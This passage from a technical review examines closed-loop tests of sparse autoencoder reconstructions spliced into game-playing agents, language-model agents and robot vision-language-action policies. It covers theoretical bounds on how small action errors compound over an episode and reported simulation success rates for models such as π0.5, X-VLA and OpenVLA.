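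Work on chess has a similar gap. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) judges its SAE by R² and by the number of active features, which averaged 73 for a 256-number activation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trains SAEs on networks for chess and Othello, and uses the games as a benchmark because the board state provides known features to look for. Lin and colleagues report that the errors of their sparse replacements averaged less than 30% of the length of the original outputs. They also tested the original network on chess puzzles, where it solved 99.6% of those with a checkmate in one move and 70.7% of those with a checkmate in five. A natural next step would be to run the longer puzzles with the replacements in place, since damage would be easier to see on those puzzles.

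Jiao and colleagues did compare outputs, and found that reconstructions from their 16,384-feature SAEs closely preserved both Maia-2's choice of moves and its predicted chances of winning at every skill level. This was a relatively easy test, because the SAEs replaced only the MLP outputs. They also averaged the network's eight tokens before encoding, which probably did little harm in the last layer because Maia-2 itself averages the tokens before choosing a move.

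*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, reports the nearest thing to a score for Othello. The network predicts legal moves on a 6×6 board, and 99.62% of its top predictions are legal. With SAEs or sparse MLP replacements trained to preserve the network's predictions, accuracy stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% at every layer. Even the small drop to 99.3% almost doubles the number of illegal predictions. Accuracy doesn't measure how well the network plays, because its training rewarded legal moves, not wins.

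A full test for a chess network could be a match between the original and the spliced policy. If they are equally strong, each should score 50%, counting a draw as half a point. A score of 45% corresponds to a gap of about 35 points on Elo, chess's usual rating scale. Detecting that gap takes close to 800 games if there are no draws, and fewer if there are many. The games need different openings, because two networks that always choose their top move will otherwise play the same game every time. A match is the wrong test for Maia-2 because it measures strength. Maia-2 is meant to copy human mistakes, so a spliced version that plays better may be a worse model.

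### Language-model agents

A language model that runs commands and reads the results is also an agent. To test an SAE on such an agent, the tester has to keep the reconstruction in place for every token the model reads or writes, let the model work through whole tasks, and compare its success rates with and without the reconstruction. If the model were scored on a saved transcript instead, its errors couldn't affect what it reads later, just as in the next-token test.

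Most SAE research on language-model agents has had other aims. One project ran SAEs over 114 GB of training transcripts from the strategy game Diplomacy to find patterns in the models' behavior, such as role-playing and switching languages. This requires informative features, but no model has to act on the reconstructions.

*Sirius* (2024) studies a different kind of approximation, in which language models save computation by using only part of the network for each token, but its results suggest what a splicing test might find. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve, the reduced models often made arithmetic mistakes or took a wrong step, then continued fluently as though the earlier work were correct. When the full model checked the output and replaced tokens to which it assigned low probability, correcting about 10% of tokens was enough to restore the full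 model's performance. An SAE's errors may follow a different pattern, but if they are also concentrated in a few important tokens, the average next-token loss could be low while the agent fails many of its tasks.

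## How small errors add up over an episode

Suppose an episode lasts 300 steps and a spliced policy picks the same action as the original on 99% of them. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that an episode has none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 99.9% agreement, it is about 74%.

Clustering can change these figures a great deal. A 1% rate means an average of three disagreements per episode. If every episode has exactly three, no episode is free of them, but if they are all concentrated in a few episodes, as many as 99% of episodes could have none.

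A disagreement may also cost very little. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 per step, so the original's return is 300. If the first disagreement ends the reward for good, the spliced policy earns the reward at step t only if it has agreed on every step so far, and its expected return is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^300 ≈ 94

If each disagreement removes only that step's reward, the expected return is 297. In both cases, about 95% of episodes contain a disagreement, but those episodes lose an average of about 216 points in the first case and about 3 in the second.

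### The performance difference lemma

An exact formula connects individual actions to the total loss. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted returns, and it's simpler without discounting. Write V(s) for the average return that the original policy still earns from state s, and Q(s, a) for the same average if the agent first takes action a. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse a is than what the original would do. The performance difference lemma is

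J_spliced − J_original = E_spliced[Σ A(s_t, a_t)]

The sum runs over the steps of an episode, and E_spliced means the average over episodes that the spliced policy plays.

To derive it, note that taking action a_t earns a reward r_t and leads to the next state, so on average

A(s_t, a_t) = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

When we add up these terms over an episode, every V(s_t) cancels except the first and the last. The last is 0 because no reward remains after the episode ends, so the sum is the episode's return minus V(s_1). The average return of these episodes is J_spliced, and the average of V(s_1) is J_original because both policies start from the same states.

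For a greedy agent, −A(s, a) is the loss ℓ(s) that VIPER uses, so by the lemma the lost return is the sum of ℓ(s) over the states the spliced policy visits. Averaging ℓ(s) over recorded states can give a very different answer. V and Q here are true averages, which the network's value estimates only approximate.

The stuck mouse shows how much the loss on recorded states can differ from the loss on the states the spliced policy visits. Suppose the original policy reaches the cheese in 20 moves, the step limit is 100, and the reconstruction changes the fifth move to "do nothing". Doing nothing once at step 5 loses no reward, because the original could still reach the cheese at step 21, so the loss on recorded states is 0. But the spliced policy is still on the same square at step 85, when the mouse needs all 16 remaining steps to reach the cheese. Doing nothing then lowers the expected return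 from 10 to 0. The whole loss comes from a state that the original never reaches, since the number of steps left is part of the state.

### Bounds that grow with the length of the episode

A tester who has only recorded episodes can't compute the lemma's sum, but can put a limit on it. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied networks that learn to copy an expert's actions. In a splicing test, the original network plays the part of the expert and the spliced policy is the copy. Let ε be the share of the original policy's states in which the two disagree, T the number of steps, and suppose the reward for a step lies between 0 and 1. Their bound is then

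J_original − J_spliced ≤ T²ε

An episode of the original policy contains Tε disagreements on average, so the share of episodes with at least one is at most Tε. Until the first disagreement, both policies are in the same states and earn the same reward. After it, the spliced policy can lose at most T in reward, so its expected loss per episode is at most T²ε.

With 300 steps and ε at 1%, the bound is 900, three times the total reward, so it is uninformative. With ε at 0.1%, the bound is 90, and the true loss would be about 41 if the disagreements were independent and the first one stopped all further reward.

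No smaller bound holds for every task, because all the disagreements could happen on the first step. A fraction Tε of episodes would then go wrong immediately, and each could lose the full T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen that resembles the next-token test. A network predicts a sequence one item at a time. It is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, so it makes 3 errors in 300 items. When it receives its own previous output instead, the formula they quote gives about 126 errors. This would happen if, for instance, every item is 0 or 1 and should repeat the one before, because a mistake then makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it.

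The same paper has a bound that grows only linearly with T:

J_original − J_spliced ≤ uTε̂

Here ε̂ is the share of states visited by the spliced policy in which it disagrees with the original policy, and u is the most that one different action can add to the loss if the original policy takes over right after it. The bound follows from the lemma because an episode contains Tε̂ disagreements on average and each adds at most u to the loss. If u is 1 and ε̂ is 1%, the loss over 300 steps is at most 3.

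A small u means that the original policy can recover from a mistake within a few steps. Some robot policies may recover poorly. Grant and colleagues cite tests in which slightly moving the objects reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% on all LIBERO tasks, while π0.5 reached at most 38%. If a spliced policy knocks a bowl a few centimetres out of place, even the original policy may be unable to finish the task.

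The recorded rate ε cannot replace ε̂ in the linear bound. The stuck mouse agrees with the original on 19 of 20 recorded states (95%), but on only the first 4 of 100 steps in the episode it plays.

### Trust-region bounds

PPO descends from trust-region methods, which limit how far each training update can move the policy. The theory behind them also bounds how much the return can fall when the policy changes. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) start from the sum of advantages over the original policy's states, which a recorded-state test can estimate. This sum accurately approximates the change in return when the policy changes very little. For larger changes, they subtract a penalty because the new policy visits different states.

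Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derived a version that uses the average divergence instead of the largest. For discounted returns, it is

J_spliced − J_original ≥ (1 / (1 − γ)) E_original[Ā(s) − (2γM / (1 − γ)) TV(s)]

Ā(s) is the average advantage of the spliced policy's actions in state s, and M is the largest absolute value of Ā(s) across all states. E_original averages over the states the original policy visits, giving earlier steps more weight because of discounting.

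Suppose γ is 0.99 and the reward is at most 1 per step, so the discounted return can't exceed 100. If M is 1 and splicing moves 1% of the probability on average, the penalty is 198, which is more than the agent could lose. The penalty falls to 1 only if splicing moves about 0.005% of the probability. A tester who knew only the average KL divergence would need it to be below about 5 billionths of a nat to guarantee a penalty that small. M is also hard to measure, because the largest value may occur in a state that isn't in the recordings.

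Schulman and colleagues' bound uses the largest KL divergence in any state. They say that training with the penalty this bound implies would make the updates "very small", so their practical method limits the average KL instead. The agents they trained this way still tended to improve with each update, which suggests that the theoretical penalty is far larger than many tasks require. This is only indirect evidence about splicing, because training selects changes that should raise the return, and an SAE's errors aren't selected this way.

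Without discounting, 1 / (1 − γ) is infinite, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds that use the length of the episode instead. These can be just as loose. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, consider a language model that writes 4,096 tokens for a total reward of at most 1. Their two policies differ partly because different software runs the same model with slightly different rounding, a disturbance much like a splice. Even if the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 nats at every token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. Under further assumptions about the divergence over the whole sequence, their best new bounds are between about 4 and 8.

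Those figures limit the error of an estimate made from the original policy's states. For an agent that samples its actions, a simpler bound limits the lost return directly. The KL divergence between whole episodes of the two policies is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the original's episodes, because the environment responds to both policies in the same way. Applying Pinsker's inequality to whole episodes gives

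|J_spliced − J_original| ≤ R √(K / 2)

Here K is the average total of KL(π ‖ π̂) over an original episode, and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible return. In Li and colleagues' example, K is at most about 0.41, so the return can change by at most 0.45, which is below 1 but still a large share of the reward. An agent with 300 steps and an average KL of 0.001 nats per step could lose at most 39% of R. To guarantee a loss below 5%, its average KL would have to be below about 0.000017 nats per step.

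This bound doesn't help with a greedy agent, because a single changed action makes K infinite.

### When the length of the episode stops mattering

For greedy agents, it is better to count episodes than steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the inequality

J_original − J_spliced ≤ Rp

where p is the share of episodes with at least one disagreement. Both policies visit the same states until they first disagree, so p is the same on the original's episodes as on the spliced policy's, and a tester can estimate it from recordings. If p is 2%, the average loss is at most 2% of R, whether the episodes last 50 steps or 5,000.

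This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Since p is at most Tε, the loss is at most RTε. If the agent can earn 1 per step, R equals T and the bound becomes T²ε. Episode length matters only if longer episodes contain more disagreements or offer more reward. In the maze, R is fixed, so length matters only if p grows with it.

Foster and colleagues also show that training can keep p small. Their network learns from n expert episodes by maximising the probability it gives to the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert, the upper bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n and doesn't depend on episode length. This requires that the total reward stays within a fixed range, that some setting of the network can match the expert exactly, and that the network doesn't need to learn a separate rule for each step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider,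 longer episodes didn't increase the loss with rewards adjusted for length.

The inequality holds for any two policies, so it applies to a spliced greedy policy. The training guarantee doesn't apply, because ordinary SAE training doesn't take the actions into account. An SAE with only k active features also usually can't reproduce every activation exactly, so training it on more episodes may not bring p close to zero.

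The loss can be small even when p is large. In the opening example, p is 95% and the bound allows a loss of 285 points, but the agent loses only 3 points if each disagreement loses it one step.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Two continuous actions are almost never exactly equal, so p is close to 1 for nearly any reconstruction and the inequality gives no information. How errors add up depends on whether the small differences in the actions shrink or grow over the episode.

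Suppose each step multiplies the agent's distance from its intended path by a factor a, then adds a new error e. If a is 0.9, the distance never exceeds 10e. If a is 1.05, it reaches about 2,600e after 100 steps.

An imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that some of these systems cause such growth for any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from the expert's recordings alone. Over H steps, the loss can be at least proportional to 1.05^H times the achievable error on the expert's states, until it reaches a cap. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and more than 2 million after 300.

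The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and any policy that imitates the expert well risks making the real system unstable.

They also prove a more encouraging result. If the copy itself keeps the system stable, the loss is at most a constant times the sum of its action errors on the expert's states. The constant is

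C(2 + L) / (1 − ρ)

C describes how strongly a disturbance affects the system when the copy controls it, ρ describes how slowly the effect fades, and L limits how fast the copy's action can change with the state. For example, if C and L are 1 and ρ is 0.9, the constant is 30. An action error of 0.001 on each of 300 steps would then raise the total penalty by at most 9 points, in a task where each step's penalty lies between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with the state and action.

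Part of this theory applies to a spliced network, because an SAE, like the learners in the proof, trains only on recordings and has no information about how the environment would respond to an error. Nothing in this training favours errors that keep the robot stable. But the proof concerns the worst case over a family of tasks, so it doesn't imply that any particular splice will fail.

The smoothness assumption fits less well. When the activation changes slightly, a TopK autoencoder can swap one of its k features for another with nearly the same score but a different direction, so the reconstruction jumps. OpenVLA's choice between bins can jump too. Strictly, neither result covers such a policy, and only a closed-loop test can show whether it stays stable.

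Simchowitz and colleagues also ran experiments on one of these hard systems. A network trained to copy the expert's actions by minimising squared error drifted steadily further from the expert's path. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions before observing the state again. π0.5 also plans many actions at once, which may be one reason it tolerates splicing better than OpenVLA, though the two models differ in many other ways.

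### Errors that repeat

An SAE's error is a fixed function of the activation, so similar states tend to produce similar errors. Formulas that assume independent errors can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate their combined effect.

Suppose splicing moves a robot's hand 0.1 mm too far to the left at every step, and nothing corrects it. After 300 steps, the hand is 30 mm off. If each error went left or right at random, the hand would typically be only about 1.7 mm off. Feedback from the camera reduces both figures but doesn't remove the difference. If the policy corrects 10% of the existing offset at every step, the offset settles at 1 mm with constant errors and is typically about 0.23 mm with random ones.

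Repeated errors can also concentrate the damage in particular levels. Suppose an SAE fails to reconstruct the cheese only when it is near the bottom-left corner. The agent may then take a wrong turn in every maze with the cheese there and in no others. The average agreement could be the same as for an SAE with scattered errors, but far fewer episodes would deviate. Running one maze repeatedly wouldn't reveal this pattern, so for a fixed number of episodes, a tester learns more from new levels than from new random seeds on the same levels.

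Repetition does no harm, however long the episode lasts, if the error always falls in a direction that the later layers ignore.

### States outside the dictionary's training data

Once the spliced policy chooses a different action from the original agent, it can reach states that are rare or absent in the original agent's recordings. The dictionary may lack the features needed to reconstruct activations in those states, and the larger reconstruction error can cause another wrong action, which takes the agent further from the recorded states.

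In the maze, for instance, the original policy may almost never enter some kinds of dead end. If the spliced policy enters one by mistake, the network may represent the need to turn back in a direction that was almost always inactive during SAE training. Training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn that direction, because omitting it adds almost nothing to the average error. Without it, the agent might stay in the dead end, even though the original policy would walk out.

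This mechanism is plausible, but it remains untested until someone measures reconstruction error in the states that spliced agents reach. The dictionary may reconstruct an unfamiliar picture well if the picture consists of familiar features, such as walls, a mouse and cheese in a new arrangement. The original network may also behave badly in unfamiliar states, in which case the SAE didn't cause the failure to recover.

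Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation learning works much better when the expert's demonstrations cover a sufficiently wide range of states. Something similar may be true of sparse autoencoders, which is one reason to consider retraining them on states the agent visits when it runs on their reconstructions.

### Finding where an episode goes wrong

The same drop in return can come from one early mistake that ruined the episode or from many small ones that added up. Several measurements over time can help distinguish the two, and most need little extra code.

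If a network has no memory and only one layer is spliced, the hook still receives the activation the original network would compute for the current observation. It can therefore record the reconstruction error at every step of a closed-loop episode before overwriting the activation. The tester should divide the error at every step by the same variance, taken from the original network's episodes, because otherwise a change in variance could look like a change in error.

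The tester should then compare the curve with one from the original agent's episodes, since later steps may be harder to reconstruct. Episodes that end early also distort the average. In the maze, successful episodes finish quickly, so the late steps come mostly from mice that are lost or stuck. Plotting successes and failures separately shows this effect.

If the error rises only after the first disagreement, unfamiliar states are a likely cause. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the earlier steps are by definition those where the SAE was accurate enough to preserve the action. Recorded steps from the same phase of the task are a fairer baseline for the later steps.

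For a greedy agent, the tester can measure the **time to first disagreement** by finding the first step in each recorded episode at which splicing changes the action. This takes no new runs, because the recording is also a valid closed-loop episode up to that step. The risk at each step is the number of first disagreements at that step divided by the number of episodes still running with no earlier disagreement.

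If the risk of a disagreement were 1% at every step, half of long episodes would contain one by step 69. A jump in the risk at one point, such as when the agent chooses between two routes, suggests a specific failure. If the agent samples its actions, both runs need to use the same random numbers. For continuous actions, the tester has to choose a threshold. For instance, paired runs might count as disagreeing from the first step at which the robot's hand positions differ by more than 1 cm.

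**Splicing part of an episode.** Ross and colleagues prove their linear bound using a policy that follows the copy for the first t steps and the expert afterwards. A tester can run this policy by removing the hook after step t. The difference in return between two values of t is exactly the sum of the lemma's advantages for the steps in between. If the success rate is 90% without splicing, 89% with the first 100 steps spliced and 70% with the first 200 spliced, then steps 101 to 200 account for 19 of the 20 points lost.

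The reverse experiment runs the original model first and adds the splice later. Together, the two experiments can show whether early errors make later ones worse. Suppose splicing either half of an episode lowers success from 90% to 86%, but splicing both halves lowers it to 60%. If the two losses added up, the rate would be 82%. The other 22 points are lost because splicing the first half leaves the agent in states where splicing the second half does more damage.

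If a policy plans several movements at once, the tester should switch between the spliced and original policies only when a new plan begins. If the policy has a memory, the original policy inherits whatever changes the splice made to it, so an early splice can keep causing errors after the hook is removed.

A simulator that can return to a saved state allows an even finer test. The vine method of Schulman and colleagues starts several short runs from one state, each with a different first action but the same random numbers. To test a splice, the tester should take the saved states from the spliced policy's episodes. One run starts with the original policy's action and another with the spliced policy's action, and the original policy then plays both to the end. The average difference in return gives the loss at that state without using the network's value estimates.

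To measure agreement in a closed loop, the tester runs the original network on every observation the spliced policy meets and compares the two networks' actions. Suppose they agree on 99.9% of recorded states, but the spliced policy spends 4% of its steps in states the original never reaches, and there they agree only 80% of the time. Closed-loop agreement is then 99.1%, so the two disagree nine times as often as they do on recorded states.

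One long failure can dominate this figure, as with the mouse that disagrees on 96 of 100 steps. Averaging within each episode and plotting all the averages shows whether the gap comes from a few stuck agents or a general decline.

The gap can also be small when splicing has ruined the episode. If a robot's arm freezes in a position from which the intact network wouldn't move either, the two policies agree on every step from then on. A long enough episode could fail with agreement close to 100%, because the policies disagreed only on the few early steps that brought the arm there.

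## What closed-loop tests on robot policies have found

Two research groups have measured how often robot policies succeed while running on SAE reconstructions. Grant and colleagues ran the larger set of tests, with more than 520 SAEs for five vision-language-action models, and Jin and colleagues tested two models. All of these success rates come from simulation. On physical robots, both groups edited features or injected recorded activations instead of testing plain reconstructions.

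### Five policies and three kinds of SAE

The five policies differ in size and in how they produce movements. π0.5 (3 billion parameters), X-VLA (0.9 billion) and SmolVLA (450 million) use flow matching. GR00T N1.5 (3 billion) refines noise with a diffusion transformer. OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion), a modified version of OpenVLA, outputs continuous numbers directly. Each policy ran on four ten-task LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10).

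Grant and colleagues compared three ways of training TopK autoencoders with k = 64:

- **Per-token:** the SAE encodes and reconstructs each action token separately.
- **Averaged:** the SAE encodes the average over all action tokens, and the hook writes the same reconstruction at every position.
- **Temporal:** the SAE encodes each token separately, but training also pushes the codes of consecutive steps to be similar.

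They replaced the activations at one layer at a time and averaged the success rates over layers.

| Policy | Original | Per-token | Averaged | Temporal | NMSE, per-token | NMSE, temporal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 71.5% | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 35.1% | 0.002 | 0.108 |
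| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 46.2% | 0.072 | 0.342 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 76.2% | 0.010 | 0.008 |

With per-token SAEs, the drop in success rate ranges from almost nothing for SmolVLA to 44.6 points for X-VLA. SmolVLA's result is weak evidence that the reconstructions preserve what the policy needs, because replacing the same activations with zeros lowers its success rate by only about ten points. X-VLA never succeeds with a zeroed layer, so even its 50.6% success rate on reconstructions shows that they preserve much of what the policy needs.

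A summary score depends heavily on which SAE is used. For each policy, the paper's summary chart shows the success rate with the best of the three SAEs, divided by the original success rate. X-VLA scores 84% by this measure, but would score 53% with the per-token SAE alone.

### What averaging removes

For π0.5, the averaged SAE has an R² above 0.95, but the policy's success rate is 3.3% when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. The two numbers probably describe different things. The SAE was trained on averages, and its R² presumably measures how well it reconstructs them. The success rate is measured while the hook overwrites 50 different activations with the reconstructed average.

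Suppose a plan has two movements, and one number in the activation is −1 for the movement to the left and +1 for the movement to the right. The average is 0. An SAE can reconstruct that average perfectly, but the hook then writes 0 at both positions instead of −1 and +1. Comparing the written values with the original tokens would reveal the problem before running the robot.

Policies consistently failed more often with averaged SAEs than with per-token ones. On LIBERO-10, Grant and colleagues ran 2,500 episodes with each kind and got 69.9% success with per-token SAEs and 0.4% with averaged ones. On the Goal suite, they trained SAEs from three random seeds at two layers. The per-token SAEs reached 80.0% and 86.7% success, and the averaged ones 20.0% and 6.7%. Per-token SAEs also did better when both kinds were trained on a quarter or half of the data.

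Averaging did less harm in the last layers of PaliGemma, the vision-language part of π0.5. On the Object suite, the intact policy succeeded 87.5% of the time. Success fell to 0% when the team averaged at any of layers 0 to 12, but only to 60–85% at layers 14 to 17. The team suggests that activations in the late layers vary little from one position to another.

The layer's position is a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. The network discards layer 17's output, and edits just before that layer can reach only a few layers of the action-producing part. When Jin and colleagues switched off 16 random active features at layer 0, success on the Goal suite fell from 97.8% to 8%. Doing the same at layer 16 changed success by about two points or less on every suite. High success with averaged activations at such a late layer therefore doesn't show that the average contains everything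 the policy needs.

X-VLA and GR00T seem to still work when activations are averaged in the parts that produce actions, but not in the parts that process the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, then restored the goal by adding the difference between activations under the real and filler instructions. In X-VLA's first layer, this edit led to 50 successes in 90 episodes, compared with 54 when they added it to a per-token SAE's reconstruction and only 2 when they averaged both the activations and the edit. Averaging the edit without an SAE led to 14 successes, so averaging alone removes most of the information about the goal.

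Averaging may still suit researchers who only want to find features. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained most of their SAEs on activations averaged over all tokens of a step. They argue that the natural unit for robot data is one step, which spans many tokens. Averaging also saves storage, because keeping the activations of every token at a single layer for 2,000 episodes would take about 3.5 terabytes. The SAEs they tried training on separate tokens had features that were harder to interpret. An averaged code can show that the robot is about to grasp something without preserving the differences between the 50 movements it has planned.

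### More active features help

The π0.5 results above use 64 active features per token. Grant and colleagues also tried 32 and 128, at layers 5 and 11 of the action-producing part, with 30 episodes for each combination of layer and suite. Adding up the eight combinations gives these success rates:

| Active features | Original | Per-token | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 87.5% | 45.4% | 1.3% |
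| 128 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 4.2% |

Going from 32 to 128 features removes almost all of the loss for per-token SAEs but hardly helps the averaged ones. This makes sense because a larger budget can reduce the reconstruction error but can't restore differences that averaging has already removed.

With 128 features, the measured success rate drops by only 0.4 points, but the test is small enough that the true drop could be about eight points. Success on the three shorter suites is 89.4%, compared with 86.7% originally. On LIBERO-10, it is 73.3%, compared with 83.3% originally, but 60 spliced episodes are too few to tell whether that gap is real.

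As with the Heist results, a success rate should be reported with the number of active features. An activation in this part of π0.5 has 1,024 numbers, so a code with 128 active features is still fairly compact, but it has four times as many active features as the code that lost half of the successes. A researcher who wants short explanations of each action may not be able to use the SAE that preserves behaviour best.

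### When reconstruction error gives the wrong ranking

Except for X-VLA, policies with larger per-token errors also have larger drops in success rate. In order of increasing error, the drops are 0.1 points for SmolVLA, 3.9 for GR00T, 8.6 for π0.5 and 15.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. X-VLA has the second-smallest error, 0.008, which is less than half of π0.5's, but it loses almost half of its successes.

Comparing two SAEs for the same policy is a fairer test of reconstruction error than comparing policies, since one policy may be more sensitive to error than another. In four of the five policies, the temporal SAE has a larger error than the per-token SAE and a lower success rate. In GR00T, the fifth, its error is smaller (0.008 compared with 0.010), but its success rate is still 3.8 points lower. That difference in success rate is small, though, and ruling out chance would take roughly 900 episodes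 with each SAE, even if the episodes were independent.

Grant and colleagues think the temporal SAEs fail because they lose information about the phase of the task. Training made the codes of neighbouring steps almost identical, raising their cosine similarity from about 0.86 to 0.997 in π0.5. An SAE could lose the small differences between steps and still explain most of the variance, even if the policy needs those differences to close the gripper at the right time.

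The team's explanation may be true, but worse reconstructions are a simpler explanation for most of the results. Reconstruction error grew about fivefold in OpenVLA-OFT and fiftyfold in SmolVLA. In OpenVLA-OFT, the temporal SAEs were trained on much less data, and the similarity of neighbouring codes reached only 0.717. GR00T is the best evidence for the team's explanation because it is the only policy whose success fell without an increase in error. The team also used only the default strength for the extra training term, and a weaker one might do less harm.

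SmolVLA succeeded less often when it ran on the temporal SAE's reconstructions (35.1%) than when zeros replaced the same activations (about 57%). The SAE's NMSE of 0.108 means that it explained about 89% of the variance, so its reconstructions were far closer to the original activations than zeros were, at least in squared error. The remaining error must have been especially harmful to the policy.

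Another puzzle is that X-VLA does much better with averaged activations than with per-token ones. Grant and colleagues say its activations are nearly the same at every position, which would explain why averaging does little harm, but not why encoding each token separately does more. One possible explanation is that a per-token SAE makes a slightly different error at each position, so planned movements that should be similar end up different, whereas an averaged SAE makes the same error everywhere and may shift the whole plan without making it uneven. Adding one token's error to all positions would test this.

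SAEs can also have a low error on one simulated robot and a high error on another. X-VLA's SAEs for LIBERO had an NMSE of 0.010 at layer 0 on LIBERO activations. On activations from WidowX, a different simulated robot, the error rose to 0.66, and by the middle layers the SAEs did no better than predicting the average activation. Switching robots is a much bigger change than a spliced policy's mistakes would normally cause, but the result shows that these SAEs can fail outside their training data.

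The same mismatch between reconstruction and control appears in research on action tokenizers, which compress a robot's movements into tokens for a policy to predict. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compared several tokenizers. One based on the discrete cosine transform reconstructed movements less accurately than one based on principal components, but its success rate was three points higher. An autoencoder had the smallest reconstruction error but not the highest success rate.

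### Short and long tasks

If small errors compound over an episode, splicing should do more harm on longer tasks. The per-token results for π0.5 fit this expectation, but those for OpenVLA-OFT mostly don't:

| Suite | π0.5, original | π0.5, spliced | Change | OFT, original | OFT, spliced | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 92.8% | 90.0% | −2.8 | 92.4% | 78.2% | −14.2 |
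| Object | 87.6% | 81.9% | −5.7 | 99.2% | 86.6% | −12.6 |
| Goal | 93.2% | 83.1% | −10.1 | 98.8% | 81.0% | −17.8 |
| LIBERO-10 | 86.0% | 70.3% | −15.7 | 91.2% | 74.5% | −16.7 |

For π0.5, each success rate with spliced reconstructions comes from 360 episodes and each original rate from 250, so the loss on Spatial could be zero, but the loss on LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks, is clearly real. With the temporal SAEs, the loss varies even more, from 4.5 points on Spatial to 39.3 on LIBERO-10. The averaged SAEs fail on every suite, with success rates between 1.1% and 8.1%, so they offer no useful comparison.

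A rough calculation shows that length could matter this much. In GR00T's experiments, episodes lasted an average of 108 steps on Goal and 303 on LIBERO-10. Suppose π0.5's episodes have similar lengths and splicing adds the same risk of failure at every step. On Goal, the spliced policy keeps 89.2% of the original successes. Over 303 steps, the same risk would leave

0.892^(303/108) ≈ 0.73

of them, or a success rate of about 62% on LIBERO-10. The measured rate is 70.3%, so length alone could more than account for the extra loss compared with Goal.

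But the suites also differ in other ways. LIBERO-10 tasks often have several parts and cover a wider mix of objects, goals and layouts, so an SAE has more to represent. The original policy also fails more often on LIBERO-10, which suggests it has less room for error there. π0.5 loses 2.8 points on Spatial but 10.1 on Goal, though both are shorter suites. OpenVLA-OFT loses slightly more on Goal than on LIBERO-10.

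These results are consistent with compounding errors but don't demonstrate them. Splicing in the reconstruction for only part of each LIBERO-10 episode would be a better test, because the task would stay the same.

### Why OpenVLA fails

Grant and colleagues first tried SAEs on the original OpenVLA. The SAEs explained 87–96% of the variance, but the policy succeeded in 0% of episodes at every layer except the last. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same thing with their own SAEs. Success fell from 68.0% to 0.0% at layers 0 and 16, 0.2% at layer 24 and 34.8% at layer 31, the last one. The result doesn't seem to depend on the SAE's training seed. On 100 Goal episodes, three last-layer SAEs trained from different seeds averaged 32% success, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% for the intact policy.

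Both groups blame OpenVLA's binned actions. A small error can change which bin the policy picks, and the policy uses each choice as input to the next.

Grant and colleagues support this explanation by comparing OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter backbone and averages 80.1% with per-token SAEs. The size of the reconstruction error can't explain this difference, because OFT's average error of 0.072 falls well within the original model's range. They conclude that how a policy represents actions determines whether SAEs can work on it.

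The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because OFT changes several things at once:

- It predicts continuous numbers instead of choosing bins.
- It produces all the numbers in one forward pass, so it doesn't feed earlier choices back in.
- It plans eight movements at a time. A 300-step episode needs 38 decisions instead of 300, so the robot has fewer chances to get stuck repeating one bad decision.
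- It lets tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which changes how an error spreads between positions.
- It has had different fine-tuning and is a much more reliable policy to begin with.

The explanation depends on the first two changes, but the comparison can't show which of them matters, or whether either is enough. The explanation is more plausible because the two models' average activations on the same images were almost identical in layers 1 to 15 (cosine similarity above 0.999) and differed most in the last layer (0.917 to 0.938). If the early layers carry the same information in both models, the cause must lie in later processing. However, average activations can be almost identical even when the two models' activations vary differently from image to image.

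Jin and colleagues saw the arm slow down until it barely moved. This kind of failure is harder to explain with bins alone, because small errors that pushed the choices to random bins should make the arm jerk around. The slowdown suggests that the reconstruction errors consistently push the actions towards zero, which could also happen in a policy without bins.

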